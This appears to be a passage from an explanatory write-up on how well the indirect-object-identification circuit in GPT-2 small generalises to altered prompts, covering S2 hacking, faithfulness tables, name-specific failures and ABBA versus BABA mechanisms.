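A later study ran the 26-head circuit itself on two versions of this kind of prompt. The indirect object's name occurs twice in DoubleIO prompts and three times in TripleIO prompts. No name occurs only once in either version, so the three-step rule doesn't yield an answer.

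The circuit nevertheless did far better than the full model. Most of its heads kept the functions that Wang and colleagues had described, and the name movers still attended to the indirect object and copied it. When the researchers searched for the circuit again on the new prompts, they found all the same heads and some additional connections into them.

They call the mechanism behind the circuit's success S2 hacking. It works because the circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2. When the circuit runs alone, these heads signal the repeated "John" as usual, but averages replace their outputs at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a clear signal only about "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" as they would on an ordinary prompt.

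In the full model, the duplicate token and induction heads also operate at the second "Mary", and the model has to deal with conflicting signals. The test removes the information that makes these prompts difficult.

An explanation of a model should account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes, so it is a flaw that the circuit outperforms the model here. If the circuit kept its usual logit difference of 3.10 on prompts where the full model's is only 1.23, its faithfulness score would be 3.10 / 1.23, or about 252%. The heads and most of their functions can therefore carry over to new prompts even when the score is useless as a measure of agreement with the model.

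The circuit's output can also differ from the model's on prompts much closer to the originals. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) describes a search for the inputs where a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. For the names circuit, the largest differences were far above the average even on the original task. Some of these cases followed a pattern, such as failures in romantic contexts, while others seemed random. The researchers expected larger differences on untested inputs.

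### Passive sentences, letters and a third person

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* covers a wider range of changes. Its experiments searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt instead of reusing the 26-head circuit. Each new circuit kept the top 5% of the model's connections and was then tested on the other kinds of prompt. If a circuit found on ordinary prompts works on passive sentences as well as a circuit found on passive sentences does, the model probably handles both in much the same way.

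The table gives the results for the most direct search method, which ablates each connection in turn. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Faithfulness of the circuit found on ordinary prompts | Faithfulness of the circuit found on the changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added clause repeats the indirect object | 68.4% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
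| Passive: "John was given a drink by" | 94.8% | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Three people, two of whom give the drink | 60.8% | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names | 99.8% | 0.62 | 0.90 |

On ordinary prompts, accuracy was 98.8% or 99.6%, depending on the order of the names, and the circuit's faithfulness was 0.94.

The first row complements the DoubleIO result. These circuits consist of connections that stay intact at every token position, so S2 hacking cannot inflate their scores. The circuit found on ordinary prompts closely reproduces the model's weaker preference, which suggests that largely the same components produce both the correct answers and the confusion. However, this circuit contains 5% of GPT-2 small's connections, or about 1,600, so it is much less specific than the hand-built one.

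The three-step rule predicts the model's behavior poorly on prompts with three people. When Mary, John and Sam go to the store and John and Mary give someone a drink, discarding every repeated name leaves "Sam". The rule works as well here as on the original task, but the model often fails. Its method seems to work better with two names than with three.

The letters give the opposite result. The model is almost always right and the rule applies unchanged, but the circuit found on names loses about a third of its faithfulness. The prompt ends with "Person", which has already appeared before each letter, so induction heads could help predict a letter in a way they can't for a name. The reported results don't cover individual heads, so they don't show whether the name movers copy the letter.

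Some apparent differences between prompts come from the method used to find the circuits. With EAP-IG, the faster, gradient-based method, none of the seven pairs of prompt types had circuits that both worked on the other type's prompts. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in the pair of names and letters, neither did. But when the researchers ablated connections directly, the circuits for ordinary and repeated-IO prompts worked about equally well on each other's prompts.

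The circuits for names and letters differ, but by less than their Jaccard similarity of 0.30 suggests. This score means that they shared 30% of the connections that appeared in either one. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same data reached only 0.58, while random sets of the same size would score 0.026.

### Particular names

A mechanism that copies whatever name it attends to should work for every name. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* tests the full model on all of the roughly 9 million BABA prompts that the original templates and word lists can produce. GPT-2 small gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object on 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 prompts.

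The failures were concentrated on certain names, especially when the subject was Lisa. When Lisa was the subject and Katie the indirect object, the average logit difference was 0.02, so the two names' logits were nearly equal on average. With Lisa as the subject and any other indirect object, the average was 1.82, well below the usual 3.56. Pairing Lisa with Alicia or Michelle also gave low averages, about 0.2. GPT-2 medium gave the subject a higher logit than the indirect object on only 0.044% of the prompts, and GPT-2 large did so on only 0.064%.

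An overall average hides these cases, but the cases themselves do not show which step fails. The name movers might attend to "Lisa", or they might attend to "Katie" and copy it too weakly. The model might also assign a higher probability to "Lisa" for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Measuring the heads' attention and output on these prompts would distinguish the first two possibilities, but the test recorded only the model's answers. The copy score is an average over names, so it could remain above 95% even if the heads failed to copy a few of them.

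### Does reversing the names change the mechanism?

The model may process even the two versions of the original templates differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends strongly from one token to another. It splits the head's input into the contributions of earlier components along particular directions, then removes the most influential contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

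The resulting circuits for GPT-2 small fell into two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts, which name the indirect object first, and one for BABA prompts. The 15 wordings made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped mainly by wording instead.

Name mover 9.9 appeared in both groups, but the signals it received at END differed so much that their cosine similarity was negative. Franco and colleagues conclude that the model directs the same head through different mechanisms for the two name orders. In a BABA prompt that introduced Jack and then Kelly, four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at END. In an ABBA prompt, the signals were more general cues about parallel structure.

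A single mechanism could also produce the negative similarity. The name movers have to avoid the second name in an ABBA prompt and the first in a BABA prompt, so one position signal with two opposite values, like the one Merullo and colleagues found, would give much the same result. The grouping of circuits is better evidence for a real difference because it is based on which components and directions each circuit uses, not on whether their signals point the same way.

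The descriptions of the signals are less certain. A language model wrote them from examples of text. In a separate check, also by a language model, the description fitted the signal better than it fitted random text for 63% of a large sample of GPT-2 small's signals. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive. ACC++ also stops tracing at MLPs, so it can miss earlier steps that the two name orders share.

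The connection-by-connection searches in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* suggest that the mechanisms for ABBA and BABA prompts overlap but are not identical. The circuit found on BABA prompts had a faithfulness of 0.93 on ABBA prompts, slightly better than the 0.87 of the circuit found on ABBA prompts. The ABBA circuit scored only 0.54 on BABA prompts, compared with 0.94 for the BABA circuit. The model seems to use most of the same connections for both orders, plus some that matter mainly when the subject comes first. If the mechanisms were entirely separate, each circuit should fail on the other's prompts.
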